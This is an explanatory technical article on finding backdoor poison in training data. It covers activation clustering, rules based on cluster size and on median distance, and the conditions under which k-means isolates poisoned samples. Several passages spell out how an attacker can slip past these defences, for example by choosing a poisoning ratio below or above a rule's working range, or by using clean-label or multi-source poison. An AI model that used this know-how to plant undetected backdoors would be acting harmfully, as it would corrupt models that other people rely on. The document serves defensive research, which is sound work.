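# Deciding which cluster of training data is poisoned: size, distance and cohesiveness tests for backdoors

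## Backdoors in training data and the two-way split of a class

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour in a machine-learning model that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The model works normally on all other inputs, so an ordinary accuracy test does not reveal the backdoor. An attacker can plant one by adding training samples that carry both the trigger and a wrong label, which the model learns to associate. Anyone who trains on data from outside sources, such as crowdsourced labels or customer reviews, is exposed to this poisoning.

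One family of defences searches the training set for poisoned samples. The defender trains a neural network on the suspect data, takes all the samples that share a label, and splits them into two groups according to how the network represents them internally. If the class is poisoned, one group should contain the poisoned samples. Most of the difficulty lies in deciding whether the class is poisoned at all and, if it is, which group to remove.

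### A stop sign with a sticker

In the standard example, from *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) worked with 8,612 images of US traffic signs, which a network had to sort into stop signs, speed limits and warning signs. They copied images of stop signs, pasted a picture about the size of a Post-it note onto each sign, labelled the copies as speed limits and added them to the training data. They trained a separate network for each of three pictures: a yellow square, a bomb and a flower.

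All three networks classified more than 90% of the stop signs with a sticker as speed-limit signs. Accuracy on clean images averaged 90.0% for a network without a backdoor, 90.2% for the flower network, 89.3% for the yellow-square network and 87.1% for the bomb network. Gu and colleagues also put a yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

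Here the sticker is the trigger. Stop signs are the source class, to which the poisoned samples truly belong, and speed limits are the target class, which the attacker wants the network to assign to them. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, express the attacker's goal as two conditions. F is the backdoored network, G is the network that clean data would have produced, T is the operation that adds the trigger, and t is the target class. The first condition is that F(T(x)) = t for any input x from the source class. The second is that F(x) = G(x) for any input x without the trigger. Real backdoors meet these conditions only approximately, as the traffic-sign figures show.

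In Gu and colleagues' work, a customer outsources training to the attacker, who can change anything about the process. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, call this full control. Under partial control, the attacker can tamper with data collection and perhaps with the labels, but somebody else does the training. Defences that inspect the training set only make sense under partial control, because otherwise the defender never sees the data. Chen and colleagues assume an attacker with partial control, such as a dishonest data curator or crowdworker, who can alter some fraction of the samples and their labels but not the training procedure or the finished model. A backdoor attacker must also act after training, to add the trigger to an input, for example by putting the sticker on the sign. According to NIST (2025),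 the US standards institute, backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both training and test data.

The defender holds the whole training set, trains the network and can read its internal values. In *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging*, Tamang (2026) says the defender does not know the trigger, the target class or the amount of poison. Chen and colleagues also assume that the defender has no trusted data, meaning samples known to be clean. In 2018, this assumption set their work apart from some earlier defences, which needed between 10,000 and 60,000 trusted images for a task as simple as recognising handwritten digits.

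Anyone who looks at a stop sign labeled "speed limit" can easily spot the error, but few people look through an entire training set. Some attackers use a clean-label attack, which leaves the labels correct so that there is no such error to find.

Researchers state the amount of poison either as a share of the whole dataset or as a share of the samples with the target label. For the defences discussed here, the relevant figure is the second, called the poisoning ratio p. If the target class originally made up a fraction q of the dataset, and the attacker relabels a fraction r of the dataset as the target class, then p = r / (q + r). In Tamang's experiments, poisoning 10% of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten equal classes, gives p = 0.10 / 0.20, or 50%. Poisoning 10% of a set of chest X-rays, where the target class started as about a quarter of the data, gives a ratio of 28%.

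### Activation clustering, step by step

Chen and colleagues, most of them at IBM, called their method activation clustering. They released it in IBM's open-source library of attacks and defences, which *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) documents.

The defender first trains a network on the untrusted data, including the poison, to use for diagnosis. The network has to learn the backdoor, because otherwise it would contain no trace of the backdoor to find.

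A neural network processes an input in layers of units called neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer, adds a constant and applies a simple nonlinear function. The outputs of a layer are its activations. In symbols, a_i = φ(w_i a_(i−1) + b_i), where a_i is the list of activations in layer i, w_i and b_i are the weights and constants learned in training, and φ is the nonlinear function. The final step turns the activations of the last hidden layer into a probability for each class. In the digit classifier that Gu and colleagues used, the last hidden layer has 512 neurons, so every image becomes a list of 512 numbers.

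The defender runs each training sample through the network and records its activations. Chen and colleagues found that detection on handwritten digits improved when they used only the last hidden layer. They think this is because early layers capture low-level features, which have little to do with poison and may only add noise.

Next the defender groups the samples by label. In their text, Chen and colleagues group samples by their labels in the training data, but in their pseudocode they use the labels the network predicts. *Detecting Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2021), IBM's patent on the method, also uses the predicted labels. The choice probably makes little difference, because a network that has learned the backdoor will sort most poisoned samples into the target class anyway.

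Each class is now a set of points in a space with hundreds of dimensions or more, where near and far points become hard to tell apart by distance. The defender therefore compresses each list to about ten numbers while keeping most of the variation between samples. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which the points spread out most. Independent component analysis (ICA) instead looks for directions whose values are statistically independent of one another. Chen and colleagues got better results with ICA, and keeping six, ten or fourteen components made little difference. Tamang uses PCA with ten components.

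The last step is k-means clustering with k = 2, which divides the points of a class into two clusters so that they lie as close as possible to the centre of their own cluster. *SCRUB-FL* (2026), a recent defence with activation clustering as one component, gives the formula. Choose clusters C₁ and C₂ to minimise

Σ ‖a − μ₁‖² over all a in C₁, plus Σ ‖a − μ₂‖² over all a in C₂,

where a is the list of numbers for one sample and μ₁ and μ₂ are the averages of the two clusters. The usual algorithm starts from two provisional centres, assigns each point to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until nothing changes. Given the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4, 11 and 12, it should put the first four in one cluster and the last two in the other. Chen and colleagues tried three other clustering methods as well, and preferred k-means for both speed and accuracy.

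### Why the poison should separate

A backdoored network classifies both a clean speed-limit sign and a stop sign with a sticker as "speed limit". For the clean sign it uses features it has learned to connect with speed limits, while for the poisoned sign it uses the features of a stop sign together with the sticker. Chen and colleagues expected this difference to be visible in the activations.

Gu and colleagues had already found some evidence for this. Their backdoored traffic-sign networks had neurons that became active only when the trigger was in the image. These neurons were in the last convolutional layer, somewhat earlier than the layer used for activation clustering.

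Chen and colleagues also argue that a backdoored network must still distinguish real stop signs from real speed limit signs, or the attack would show up in ordinary testing. A poisoned stop sign still looks mostly like a stop sign, so its activations should lie near those of other stop signs and away from those of speed limit signs. Training never required the network to tell apart varieties within a class, so their activations need not separate in the same way. To test this, they merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and poisoned it with 4s, 5s and 6s. In a plot of the activations, the poison lay close to the genuine 4s, 5s and 6s, while the 7s, 8s and 9s were much less clearly separated from one another.

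This is a hypothesis supported by a picture, and it holds only for attacks where the poisoned samples resemble some other class and the trigger leaves a distinct mark on the activations. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025) makes the second point, that the method's effectiveness often depends on explicit triggers.

### How well the split worked in 2018

Chen and colleagues tested the method on three datasets. The first was MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They inverted a few pixels in the bottom right corner of an image and labelled it as the next digit up, so that a 3 became a "4" and a 9 became a "0". This made every class both a source and a target. The second was LISA, a set of traffic signs cut from video taken in a moving car, which they sorted into five classes. They added an image of a Post-it to stop signs and labelled them as speed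 limits. The third was a set of film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes. They added the signature "travelerthehorse" to positive reviews and labelled them negative.

For comparison, they clustered the raw pixels of the MNIST images after the same reduction to ten components. To decide which cluster was poisoned, they retrained the network without one cluster and checked how the new network classified the removed data.

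| Data clustered | Poisoning ratio | Accuracy | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, activations | 10% | 99.97% | 99.96% |
| MNIST, raw pixels | 10% | 58.6% | 15.8% |
| MNIST, raw pixels | 33% | 90.8% | 86.4% |
| LISA, activations | 15% and 33% | 100% | 100% |
| Rotten Tomatoes, activations | 10% | 100% | 100% |

Accuracy is the share of all samples placed on the correct side. The F1 score combines the share of poisoned samples that the method finds with the share of flagged samples that are poisoned, and it is low if either is low. F1 is more useful here because, with 10% poison, a defender who declares everything clean is right 90% of the time. The 58.6% accuracy for raw pixels is therefore worse than flagging nothing. The activations contain information about the poison that is hard to get from the images directly. Results on MNIST were almost the same at poison ratios of 15% and 33%.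 Accuracy was 99.9% or higher in the experiments with merged digits and in one where the varied class of warning signs received poison from two sources.

These are early results on small models. The MNIST network had two convolutional and two fully connected layers, the traffic sign images were 32 by 32 pixels, and Chen and colleagues called the work on text an initial exploration. Each attack used a simple, fixed trigger. The poisoning ratios were also fairly high. On LISA, they could not plant a working backdoor with 10% or less of the target class poisoned, so they did not test detection at those ratios.

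Later results are more mixed. Tamang, who adds a rule about cluster size to the same pipeline, caught at least 99.5% of the poisoned chest X-rays on average. On CIFAR-10, the detection rate was 91.6% with 1% of the dataset poisoned and 96.0% with 5%. With 10% poisoned, the method flagged nothing, although the backdoor worked 97% of the time. The size rule probably caused this failure, but Tamang did not check the quality of the underlying clusters. NIST judges that methods of this type generally work better when the attacker controls a relatively large fraction of the data, and worse against stealthy attacks.

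### Two clusters, with or without poison

Even if k-means with k = 2 splits a poisoned class perfectly, it also splits a completely clean class in two, along whatever variation is largest. Given the evenly spaced numbers 1 to 6, for example, it returns the clusters {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}, although there is no natural gap between 3 and 4. The algorithm has to cut somewhere, and this cut gives the smallest total distance.

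Suppose a dataset has ten classes and the attacker has targeted one. Activation clustering splits each class in two, giving twenty clusters. If the clustering works, one of them holds the poisoned data and the other nineteen are clean. The defender must decide for each class whether it is poisoned and, if so, which of its two clusters holds the poison.

Splitting a clean class and deleting one cluster throws away a large part of the good data. Deleting the wrong cluster in a poisoned class is worse. If 150 of 1,000 samples are poisoned and the defender deletes the other 850, only poisoned samples remain in the class.

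Researchers have proposed several ways to decide which cluster is poisoned. Some use the sizes of the clusters, their distances to other classes, or how well two clusters fit the data compared with one. Others involve retraining the network without a cluster, or perturbing inputs and observing how the classification changes.

### Measuring whether a rule works

Two numbers describe the performance of any such rule. The detection rate, or true positive rate, is the share of poisoned samples that the rule flags. The false alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of clean samples that it flags. Suppose a rule flags 160 samples in the class of 1,000 with 150 poisoned, and 144 of the flagged samples are poisoned. The detection rate is 144/150, or 96%, and the false alarm rate is 16/850, or about 1.9%.

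A clean class has no poison to detect, so only the false alarm rate applies. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2023), in *Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density-based Clustering and Centroids Analysis*, report this rate separately for classes in a clean dataset, for untouched classes in a poisoned dataset, and for the clean samples within the target class. Separating the first two is useful because even the untouched classes in a poisoned dataset pass through a network with a backdoor. Guo and colleagues also check that each attack succeeded, meaning that the network sends more than 90% of triggered test inputs to the target class and its accuracy on clean inputs stays close to normal.

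Most rules produce a score and flag whatever lies beyond a threshold. A stricter threshold brings fewer false alarms but misses more poison. To compare rules without choosing one threshold, researchers plot the detection rate against the false alarm rate for every possible threshold and measure the area under the curve, or AUC. An AUC of 1 means some threshold separates poisoned from clean samples perfectly, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Even when a rule has a high AUC, the defender still has to choose a threshold, and can't calibrate it without trusted data or known poison.

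Averages can also hide how errors are distributed across classes. Rules that classify whole clusters make their errors in large blocks. An average false alarm rate of 5% over ten clean classes could mean that the rule flagged a few samples in each class, or that it flagged half of one class and nothing in the other nine.

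## Cluster size: treating the smaller group as poisoned

Counting the members of each cluster takes the least computation of any way to choose between them, and it needs no retraining or trusted data. An attacker usually contributes a minority of the samples in the target class, so if k-means has put the poison in its own cluster, that cluster should be the smaller one.

### Two versions of the rule

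The simpler version always treats the smaller cluster as poisoned. IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (*art.defences.detector.poison*) offers it under the name "smaller". TrojanVision (*training_filtering*) and BackdoorBench (*defense.ac*), two other open-source collections of backdoor attacks and defences, have the same option. *SCRUB-FL* applies it in federated learning, where many clients train a shared model without pooling their data. Each client treats the smaller cluster in every class as suspicious.

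Every class has a smaller cluster, so this version flags part of every class, even the clean ones. That may be tolerable when a later step checks the flagged samples. For instance, IBM's library can pass suspect clusters on to exclusionary reclassification. *SCRUB-FL* uses the suspect samples to train a generator of trigger-like images, so a wrongly flagged sample makes the generator less accurate. If the defender deletes everything the rule flags, a very large amount of training data is lost.

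The other version, which Chen and colleagues call relative size comparison, marks a cluster as poisoned only if it holds less than a set share of the class. The defender chooses that share by estimating how much of a class an attacker could plausibly poison. If neither cluster falls below it, the defender treats the whole class as clean. TrojanVision's default cut-off is 35%, and Tamang uses the same figure.

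The cut-off must be above the poisoned share of the target class, or the rule will miss the poison. It must also be below the smaller cluster's share of every clean class, or the rule will discard clean data. There may be no cut-off that meets both conditions.

### How evenly clean classes split

Both versions assume that poisoned samples are a minority of their class and that k-means puts them in a separate cluster. The relative-size version also assumes that k-means splits clean classes roughly in half. Chen and colleagues checked this on ten classes, clustering each with and without poison. In their experiments, k-means separated poisoned from legitimate samples more than 99% of the time, so the cluster sizes in the poisoned classes closely followed the amount of poison.

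| Class | Smaller cluster, clean class | Smaller cluster, poisoned class |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST 0 | 47% | 15% |
| MNIST 1 | 42% | 15% |
| MNIST 2 | 43% | 15% |
| MNIST 3 | 44% | 15% |
| MNIST 4 | 30% | 15% |
| MNIST 5 | 37% | 15% |
| MNIST 7, 8 and 9 merged | 30% | 15% |
| LISA speed limits | 37% | 15% |
| LISA warning signs | 45% | 29% |
| Rotten Tomatoes, negative | 44% | 9% |

In six of the ten clean classes, the smaller cluster held at least 42% of the data. Two classes split 37/63, and the 4s and the merged digits split 30/70. The merged class contains three digits in similar numbers, so a 30% cluster is about what we would expect if k-means had separated one digit from the other two. That would not explain the split in the 4s, which contain only one digit.

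On these figures, a defender who always removes the smaller cluster would discard 40% of a clean class on average. In a dataset of ten classes with 1,000 samples each, one of which is 15% poisoned, the rule would delete roughly 3,600 clean samples from the other nine classes to remove 150 poisoned ones.

A 35% cut-off does much better. It catches the poison in all ten poisoned classes and wrongly flags only two clean ones, the 4s and the merged digits, which each lose 30% of their data. A cut-off of exactly 30% would make no mistakes, but only because the smaller cluster held 29% of the data for the poisoned warning signs and 30% for those two clean classes. Chen and colleagues had poisoned 30% of the warning signs, compared with 15% in the other image classes, so that the network would learn two backdoors at once. With slightly more poison in the warning signs, no single cut-off would have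 worked for all ten classes.

### Why k-means prefers equal halves

The tendency to cut clean classes near the middle comes from k-means itself. Keefe and Marron (2023), in *Powerful significance testing for unbalanced clusters*, trace this observation to a 1967 paper by MacQueen. Xiong, Wu and Chen (2006), in *K-means clustering versus validation measures*, found that k-means tends to produce clusters of relatively uniform size. *Imbalanced Data Clustering using Equilibrium K-Means* (2024) calls this the "uniform effect" and notes that it appears even when the true groups differ greatly in size.

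This tendency helps when the class is clean, because it keeps the two clusters similar in size. But when the class contains a small amount of poison, it may cause k-means to split the clean data in half instead of separating out the poison.

Keefe and Marron simulated 60 points in a long, thin cloud and added two outliers some distance away. Anyone looking at the plot would separate the outliers from the rest, but k-means with k = 2 splits the cloud instead. To compare the two divisions, they use the cluster index, which is the sum of squared distances from the points to their own cluster centres, divided by the sum of squared distances from the points to the overall centre. Lower is better. Splitting the cloud gives an index of 0.43, while separating the outliers gives 0.67, because two points contribute too little to the total for separating them to reduce the index much.

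The same thing happened in real data, the activity of 12,478 genes in 551 kidney tumours. Three tumours stood clearly apart, but k-means did not isolate them with k = 2 or k = 3. With k = 3, it used the third cluster to divide the largest group again. Adding a cluster therefore does not guarantee that k-means will find a small batch of poisoned data.

One could change the clustering to give small groups more weight. Keefe and Marron do this by dividing each cluster's squared error by a power g of its size, where g = 0 gives ordinary k-means. With g = 0.5, the method separates the two outliers from the cloud. With g = 1, it tends to split off one or two stray points regardless of the data's structure, and they advise against it. This would hurt the size rule, because a clean class with a few odd images would produce a tiny cluster and look poisoned.

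### How far away the poison has to be

A rough calculation shows when k-means will isolate the poison. It is rough because it compares only two ways of splitting the class and makes simplifying assumptions about the shape of the data.

Let p be the fraction of the class that is poisoned, and let d be the distance between the means of the poisoned and clean samples. Suppose the clean samples follow a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ along their widest direction. Suppose this direction is perpendicular to the line between the two means, and the poisoned samples are distributed along it in the same way as the clean ones.

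Cutting a class into clusters with shares s and 1 − s, whose means lie a distance m apart, reduces the average squared distance to the cluster centres, which k-means minimises, by

s(1 − s)m².

If k-means isolates the poison, then s = p and m = d, and the reduction is p(1 − p)d².

If it instead halves the class across the widest direction, s = 1/2. The mean of one half of a Gaussian lies σ√(2/π), about 0.8σ, from the centre, so the means of the two halves are about 1.6σ apart. The reduction is ¼ × 8σ²/π = 2σ²/π, about 0.64σ². A theorem in *Statistical Significance of Clustering using Soft Thresholding* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2013) leads to the same term. The best two-way split of a Gaussian reduces its squared error by 2/π times its variance in the widest direction, however many other dimensions there are.

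Isolating the poison is the better cut when p(1 − p)d² > 2σ²/π, which rearranges to

d/σ > √(2 / (πp(1 − p))).

For k-means to find them, the poisoned samples have to lie about 2.2 standard deviations from the clean mean with 15% poison. That distance rises to 2.7 with 10% poison, 4.7 with 3%, and 8.0 with 1%. An attacker who uses less poison makes the poisoned samples harder for k-means to find, even if each one is just as unusual in the network's representation.

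Real activations will depart from this. A slanted cut may beat both of the cuts compared here, and k-means can converge to a split that isn't optimal. If the poison forms a tight clump, halving the class gains a little less than the formula predicts, and isolating the poison becomes slightly easier. The thresholds are best read as a guide to how quickly the task gets harder as p shrinks.

The dimension reduction before clustering also changes d and σ. Independent component analysis normally begins by whitening the data, which means rescaling it so that the variance is 1 in every direction that the reduction keeps. After whitening no direction is wider than any other, and the comparison changes. Let w be the standard deviation of the samples around their own group's mean, measured along the line from the clean mean to the poisoned mean. Isolating the poison now reduces the squared error by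 p(1 − p)d² / (p(1 − p)d² + w²), and halving the class along any other direction reduces it by 2/π. Isolation wins when

d/w > √(1.75 / (p(1 − p))),

which is 4.4 with 10% poison.

Because w can be much smaller than σ, this condition can be easier to meet than the previous one, even though it looks stricter. For example, clean speed-limit signs may vary widely in brightness but hardly at all in the features that a sticker activates. On this approximation, whitening helps whenever σ is more than about 1.7 times w. This may partly explain why Chen and colleagues got better results with ICA than with PCA, which does not rescale the data by default.

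Whitening cannot recover a direction that dimensionality reduction has dropped. Both methods typically keep the ten or so directions with the most variance, and poison adds only p(1 − p)d² to the variance of its direction. With very little poison, that direction may not be among those kept.

### Detection at different poisoning ratios

Guo and colleagues tested the relative-size rule over a wide range of poisoning ratios, as a baseline for their own defence. They took each of the ten MNIST digits in turn as the target, added a 3 × 3 pixel pattern to images of the other nine digits, and labelled those images as the target digit. They fixed one cut-off in advance, choosing the value that brought the average false alarm rate on clean images as close as possible to 5%.

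In the table, the required separation comes from the first formula above (without whitening), and the other figures are Guo and colleagues' averages.

| Poisoning ratio | Required d/σ | AUC | Detection rate at the fixed cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 5.1 | 0.563 | 0% |
| 5.0% | 3.7 | 0.628 | 9.9% |
| 9.6% | 2.7 | 0.757 | 39.5% |
| 13.4% | 2.3 | 0.958 | 79.2% |
| 18.6% | 2.1 | 0.997 | 99.4% |
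| 25.8% | 1.8 | 0.997 | 99.3% |
| 35.9% | 1.7 | 0.998 | 0% |
| 55.0% | 1.6 | 0.001 | 0% |

The rule is hardly better than guessing at 2.5% and almost perfect by 18.6%. A defender could not ignore the backdoors at the low end, because Guo and colleagues counted only successful attacks. An attacker on MNIST can therefore succeed while staying well below the range where the rule is useful.

For poison ratios from 5% to 18.6%, the detection rates are close to 1/10, 4/10, 8/10 and 10/10. Each rate is an average over ten target digits, so k-means most likely isolated nearly all the poison for some digits and failed completely for others. With 9.6% poison, it would have succeeded for four of the ten digits. If so, the typical separation in these networks was between 2.3 and 2.7 standard deviations, for which the formula predicts a change from failure to success at poison ratios of about 10% to 13%.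 This is a loose check because the separation was inferred from the same results, but the calculation does predict the steep rise in detection.

The type of trigger made little difference as long as the labels were wrong. When the trigger was a gradual change of brightness across the whole image instead of the small pattern, the AUC was 0.593 at 5%, 0.786 at 9.6% and 0.995 at 18.6%.

A clean-label attack with the 3 × 3 pattern was harder to catch. The AUC was 0.528 at 9.6%, 0.746 at 18.6% and 0.959 at 25.8%, but only three to five of the ten attacks succeeded at each ratio, so these averages are less precise. In this attack the poisoned images show the target digit and differ from clean ones only in the trigger, so one would expect d to be smaller and the AUC to rise only at higher ratios.

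Detection was also worse at low poisoning ratios on other datasets. For clean-label attacks on clothing images, the AUC was 0.513 at a ratio of 9.6% and 1.000 at 18.6%. On CIFAR-10, with the small pattern and wrong labels, the AUC fell to about 0.77 at the low end of the range. Detection was easier on traffic signs, where the AUC was 0.793 at 5% and 0.949 at 13.4%.

These results are hard to reconcile with those of Chen and colleagues, who separated poison from clean digits almost perfectly with 10% poison, also using MNIST and a small pattern of pixels. Chen and colleagues took the poison for each class from a single other digit, whereas Guo and colleagues mixed nine. The activations of nine different digits are probably more spread out, and their average may lie closer to the clean mean. The networks also differed, and neither paper tests which difference matters, so a minimum poisoning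 ratio found in one experiment may not apply to others.

### When poison is the majority

At a poisoning ratio of 55%, k-means separates the samples almost perfectly, into a poisoned cluster with 55% of the class and a clean cluster with 45%. But the rule treats the smaller cluster as poisoned, so it ranks nearly every clean sample as more suspicious than nearly every poisoned one. The resulting AUC is 0.001, far below chance.

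Reversing the decision would give an AUC of 0.999, but a defender who sees a 55/45 split cannot tell from the sizes alone whether to reverse it. The class could be 55% poisoned, 45% poisoned, or clean.

Poisoned samples can be a majority of one class but a small part of the whole dataset. Each MNIST digit has about 6,000 clean training images, so an attacker can make 55% of one digit's images poisoned by adding about 7,300, or 11% of the enlarged training set. The share needed falls as the number of classes grows. In a dataset with 1,000 classes of equal size, relabelling 0.1% of all samples into one class is enough to make half of that class poisoned. A defender who is confident that an attacker controls no more than 1% of the data therefore can't conclude that poisoned samples are a minority in every class.

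The reversal also depends on how well the clusters separate poisoned from clean data. On traffic signs, Guo and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.869 with 55% of the class poisoned, which is below the peak of 0.958 at 18.6% but far above zero. They do not explain this, but k-means may have left some of the poison with the clean signs. If it left a quarter of the poison there, the purely poisoned cluster would hold 41% of the class and still be the smaller one, and the AUC would be about 0.87. In their face recognition experiments, the rule did fail at 55%, as it had on MNIST.

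### Why a good ranking did not give a working cut-off

In the row for 35.9%, the AUC is 0.998 but the detection rate is zero. K-means split the target class into a poisoned cluster with about 36% of the samples and a clean one with about 64%, so any cut-off between those values would have flagged only the poison in that class. Guo and colleagues had fixed a lower cut-off in advance, so both clusters passed as clean. Their cut-off must have been between 26% and 36%, because the rule still caught the poison at a ratio of 25.8%.

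Raising the cut-off to 40% would have solved the problem for the target class. But Guo and colleagues calculate the AUC only from samples in the target class, and the cut-off has to work for the other nine digits as well. Figures from Chen and colleagues suggest how much a higher cut-off would increase false alarms. Averaged over their ten clean classes, the false alarm rate is 6% at a cut-off of 36%, 13% at 40% and 35% at 46%.

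Each false alarm flags a whole cluster, usually 30% to 50% of a clean class, so an average false alarm rate of 5% over ten classes means roughly one wrongly flagged class. A cut-off chosen to meet that target will be close to the smaller cluster's share of the most unevenly split clean class. Whether the cut-off is above or below the share of poison is a matter of luck.

Guo and colleagues concluded that no single threshold works for all poisoning ratios, and for their other datasets they reported only the AUC of activation clustering. They add that earlier papers avoided the problem by using different thresholds in different cases, which a defender can't do without knowing how much poison there is. For the relative-size rule, a high AUC means that k-means separated the target class well and that the poison was the smaller part, but it is little help in judging whether a defender would have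 detected the poison.

On MNIST, the fixed cut-off worked well between roughly 15% and 30% poison. The lower limit comes from k-means and the upper one from the cut-off. An attacker can avoid detection by using a poison rate outside this range.

### Measurements with a 35% cut-off

Tamang's experiments from September 2026 show both limits on other data. On CIFAR-10, the rule caught more than 90% of the poison at poisoning ratios of about 9% and 33%, but flagged nothing at 50%.

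A ratio of 33% is close to the 35% cut-off. On a dataset with ten equal classes, the poison exceeds 35% of the target class once the attacker relabels 5.4% of the dataset. If k-means still separates the samples as well as it did at 33%, adding slightly more poison will evade the rule.

On the chest X-rays, the rule caught 99.6% of the poison even when it made up only 1% of the dataset and 3.7% of the target class. By the approximation above (Tamang uses PCA), this requires a separation of more than four standard deviations. A solid white square in the corner of a small X-ray may well be that distinctive. Guo and colleagues' results on MNIST at 2.5% and 5% were far worse, so the poisoning ratio alone does not determine whether k-means will find the poison.

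Tamang also ran the rule on clean data. It flagged no images in any of the five X-ray runs or in three of the five CIFAR-10 runs, but in the other two CIFAR-10 runs it flagged 1,731 and 1,499. These are only 3.5% and 3.0% of the dataset, but each class has 5,000 training images, so the same counts would be 34.6% and 30.0% of a single class, both just under the cut-off. Tamang does not report how the flagged images were distributed or explain the cause, but the simplest explanation is that one clean class in each run happened to split slightly too unevenly. The five runs differed only in the random seed, so the same clean class can pass in one run and lose a third of its images in the next.

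Another recent method, from *Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks* (Lin, Ye and colleagues, 2026), tries to handle large amounts of poison by checking the size of the class as well as the sizes of its clusters. It is designed for models that learn a series of tasks one after another. The method also splits each class in two, and it keeps a class whole only if the smaller cluster holds more than 35% of the samples and the class has no more than 1.5 times as many samples as the median class. Otherwise, it marks the more compact cluster as suspicious, regardless of which is smaller. It then tries to correct the labels of the suspicious samples and recover some of them for training.

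When an attacker adds poison to a class of typical size, the class grows by a factor of 1/(1 − p), where p is the poisoned fraction of the enlarged class. This factor reaches 1.5 when a third of the class is poison, so the class-size check starts to work at about the point where the 35% cut-off stops working. In Tamang's failed case on CIFAR-10, the target class had grown to 10,000 images while the others had shrunk to about 4,400 each, so its size would have stood out.

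This check only works if the classes would otherwise be about the same size. Many real datasets have a few classes much larger than the rest, and the check would flag them for splitting even when they are clean. It also doesn't help against a clean-label attack that alters images already in the target class, because altering them doesn't change the size of the class.

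## Distance: comparing a cluster with the other classes

When a class splits 55/45, the cluster sizes do not show which cluster is poisoned, or whether either is. A distance rule instead compares each cluster's activations with those of the other classes. If a cluster labelled as speed-limit signs lies closer to the stop signs than to the rest of its own class, it may well consist of mislabelled stop signs.

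### The median rule

IBM's US patent 11,487,963, *Automatically determining whether an activation cluster contains poisonous data* (2022), covers such a rule. The rule compares the geometric medians of the clusters that activation clustering produces. The geometric median of a set of points is the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. A few outliers shift it less than they shift the average.

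Let L_i be the median of all activations with label i, and M_ij the median of cluster j within that label. The rule marks the cluster as poisoned if, for at least one other label k,

‖M_ij − L_k‖ ≤ ‖M_ij − L_i‖.

Otherwise it treats the cluster as legitimate. With ten labels, each split in two, the defender computes 30 medians and 200 distances, which takes far less computation than retraining a network.

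In the patent's example, an attacker adds a small dot to some handwritten 6s and labels them 7. Label 7 then has two clusters, one of real 7s and one of altered 6s. The altered 6s lie closer to the median of label 6 than to that of label 7, so the rule marks them, while the real 7s pass. Label 6 has only one cluster, so the cluster's median is the label's median, the distance between them is zero, and the cluster passes automatically. A class can't have a single cluster under k-means with k = 2, but it can under a method that allows a class to stay whole.

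The rule relies on poisoned samples keeping many features of their source class, as they seemed to in Chen and colleagues' plot of merged digits. If they do, the nearest other class is also a guess at the source class, which cluster sizes can't provide. The patent proposes either correctly relabelling the poisoned samples and training further on them, or removing them. If the rule is wrong, relabelling is riskier than removal because it gives wrong labels to clean samples.

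### Two clusters on a plane

Suppose the activations have two dimensions, with the median of the cluster's own label at (0, 0) and the median of another label at (10, 0).

| Cluster median | Distance to own label | Distance to other label | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 1) | 6.1 | 4.1 | poisoned |
| (2, 8) | 8.2 | 11.3 | legitimate |

The cluster at (2, 8) passes even though it is farther from its own label's median than the cluster at (6, 1) is. The border runs halfway between the two labels' medians, and here only the first coordinate determines which side a cluster is on, so even a cluster at (4, 100) would pass.

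Strong activity in neurons that respond only to the trigger, like those Gu and colleagues found, could push the poisoned samples' activations in a separate direction, far from every class. K-means would separate these samples easily, but the median rule would then let them through. The density-based defence that Guo, Tondi and Barni published in 2023 avoids this problem by testing how the cluster's displacement affects other samples.

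To classify a sample, the network computes a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's activations for each class, adds a constant, and picks the class with the highest total. Its border between two classes is therefore flat, like the median rule's, but the position depends on the learned weights. If the backdoor works, most of the poisoned samples are on the target class's side of the network's border. The median rule catches them only if they are also on the source class's side of the halfway border. If a network classified every sample by its nearest class median, the two borders would be the same, and the rule could never catch poison that the network had learned.

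It is unclear how often real poison falls between the two borders, because there seem to be no published detection or false alarm rates for the median rule.

### How close to its source the poison must stay

A simple model of the rule places the clean samples of the target class at one end of a line and the source class at the other, a distance D apart. The poison lies between them, at a distance x from the clean samples. *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense via Activation Space Manipulation* (Amula, 2025) uses a related picture to repair a backdoored model. It fine-tunes the model on a little trusted data while penalising movements in activation space with respect to the target class.

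Suppose the defender uses averages instead of medians. If a fraction p of the label is poison, the label's average moves a distance px towards the poison. The poison then lies (1 − p)x from its own label and D − x from the source class, and the rule marks it when

x/D ≥ 1/(2 − p).

With 15% poison, the poisoned data must lie at least 54% of the way from the target class to the source class for the rule to detect it. This threshold rises to 69% with 55% poison and 83% with 80% poison, so the rule weakens gradually as the share of poison grows.

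The geometric median of a label, by contrast, stays close to the larger group if the two groups are tight and far apart. Below 50% poison, it stays near the clean samples, and the poison only has to lie about halfway to the source class for the rule to catch it. Above 50%, the median shifts abruptly to the poison, which then passes because it is close to its own label's median. Real clusters are more spread out, so the change should be less abrupt. The rule doesn't explicitly assume that the poisoned cluster is the smaller one, but a large majority of poison can still defeat it.

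When poison is in a slight majority, the size rule deletes the clean cluster, whereas the median rule would more likely mark nothing. The median rule would mark the clean cluster only if some other class were closer to it than the poison is.

Poison from several source classes is also harder to catch. Suppose one source has its median at (10, 0) and another at (0, 10), and the attacker takes equal numbers of samples from each. The poisoned samples end up around (6, 1) and (1, 6). The rule would mark either group by itself. But if k-means puts both groups in one cluster, its centre is near (3.5, 3.5). That is 4.9 from the median of its own label and 7.4 from each source median, so the rule doesn't mark the cluster.

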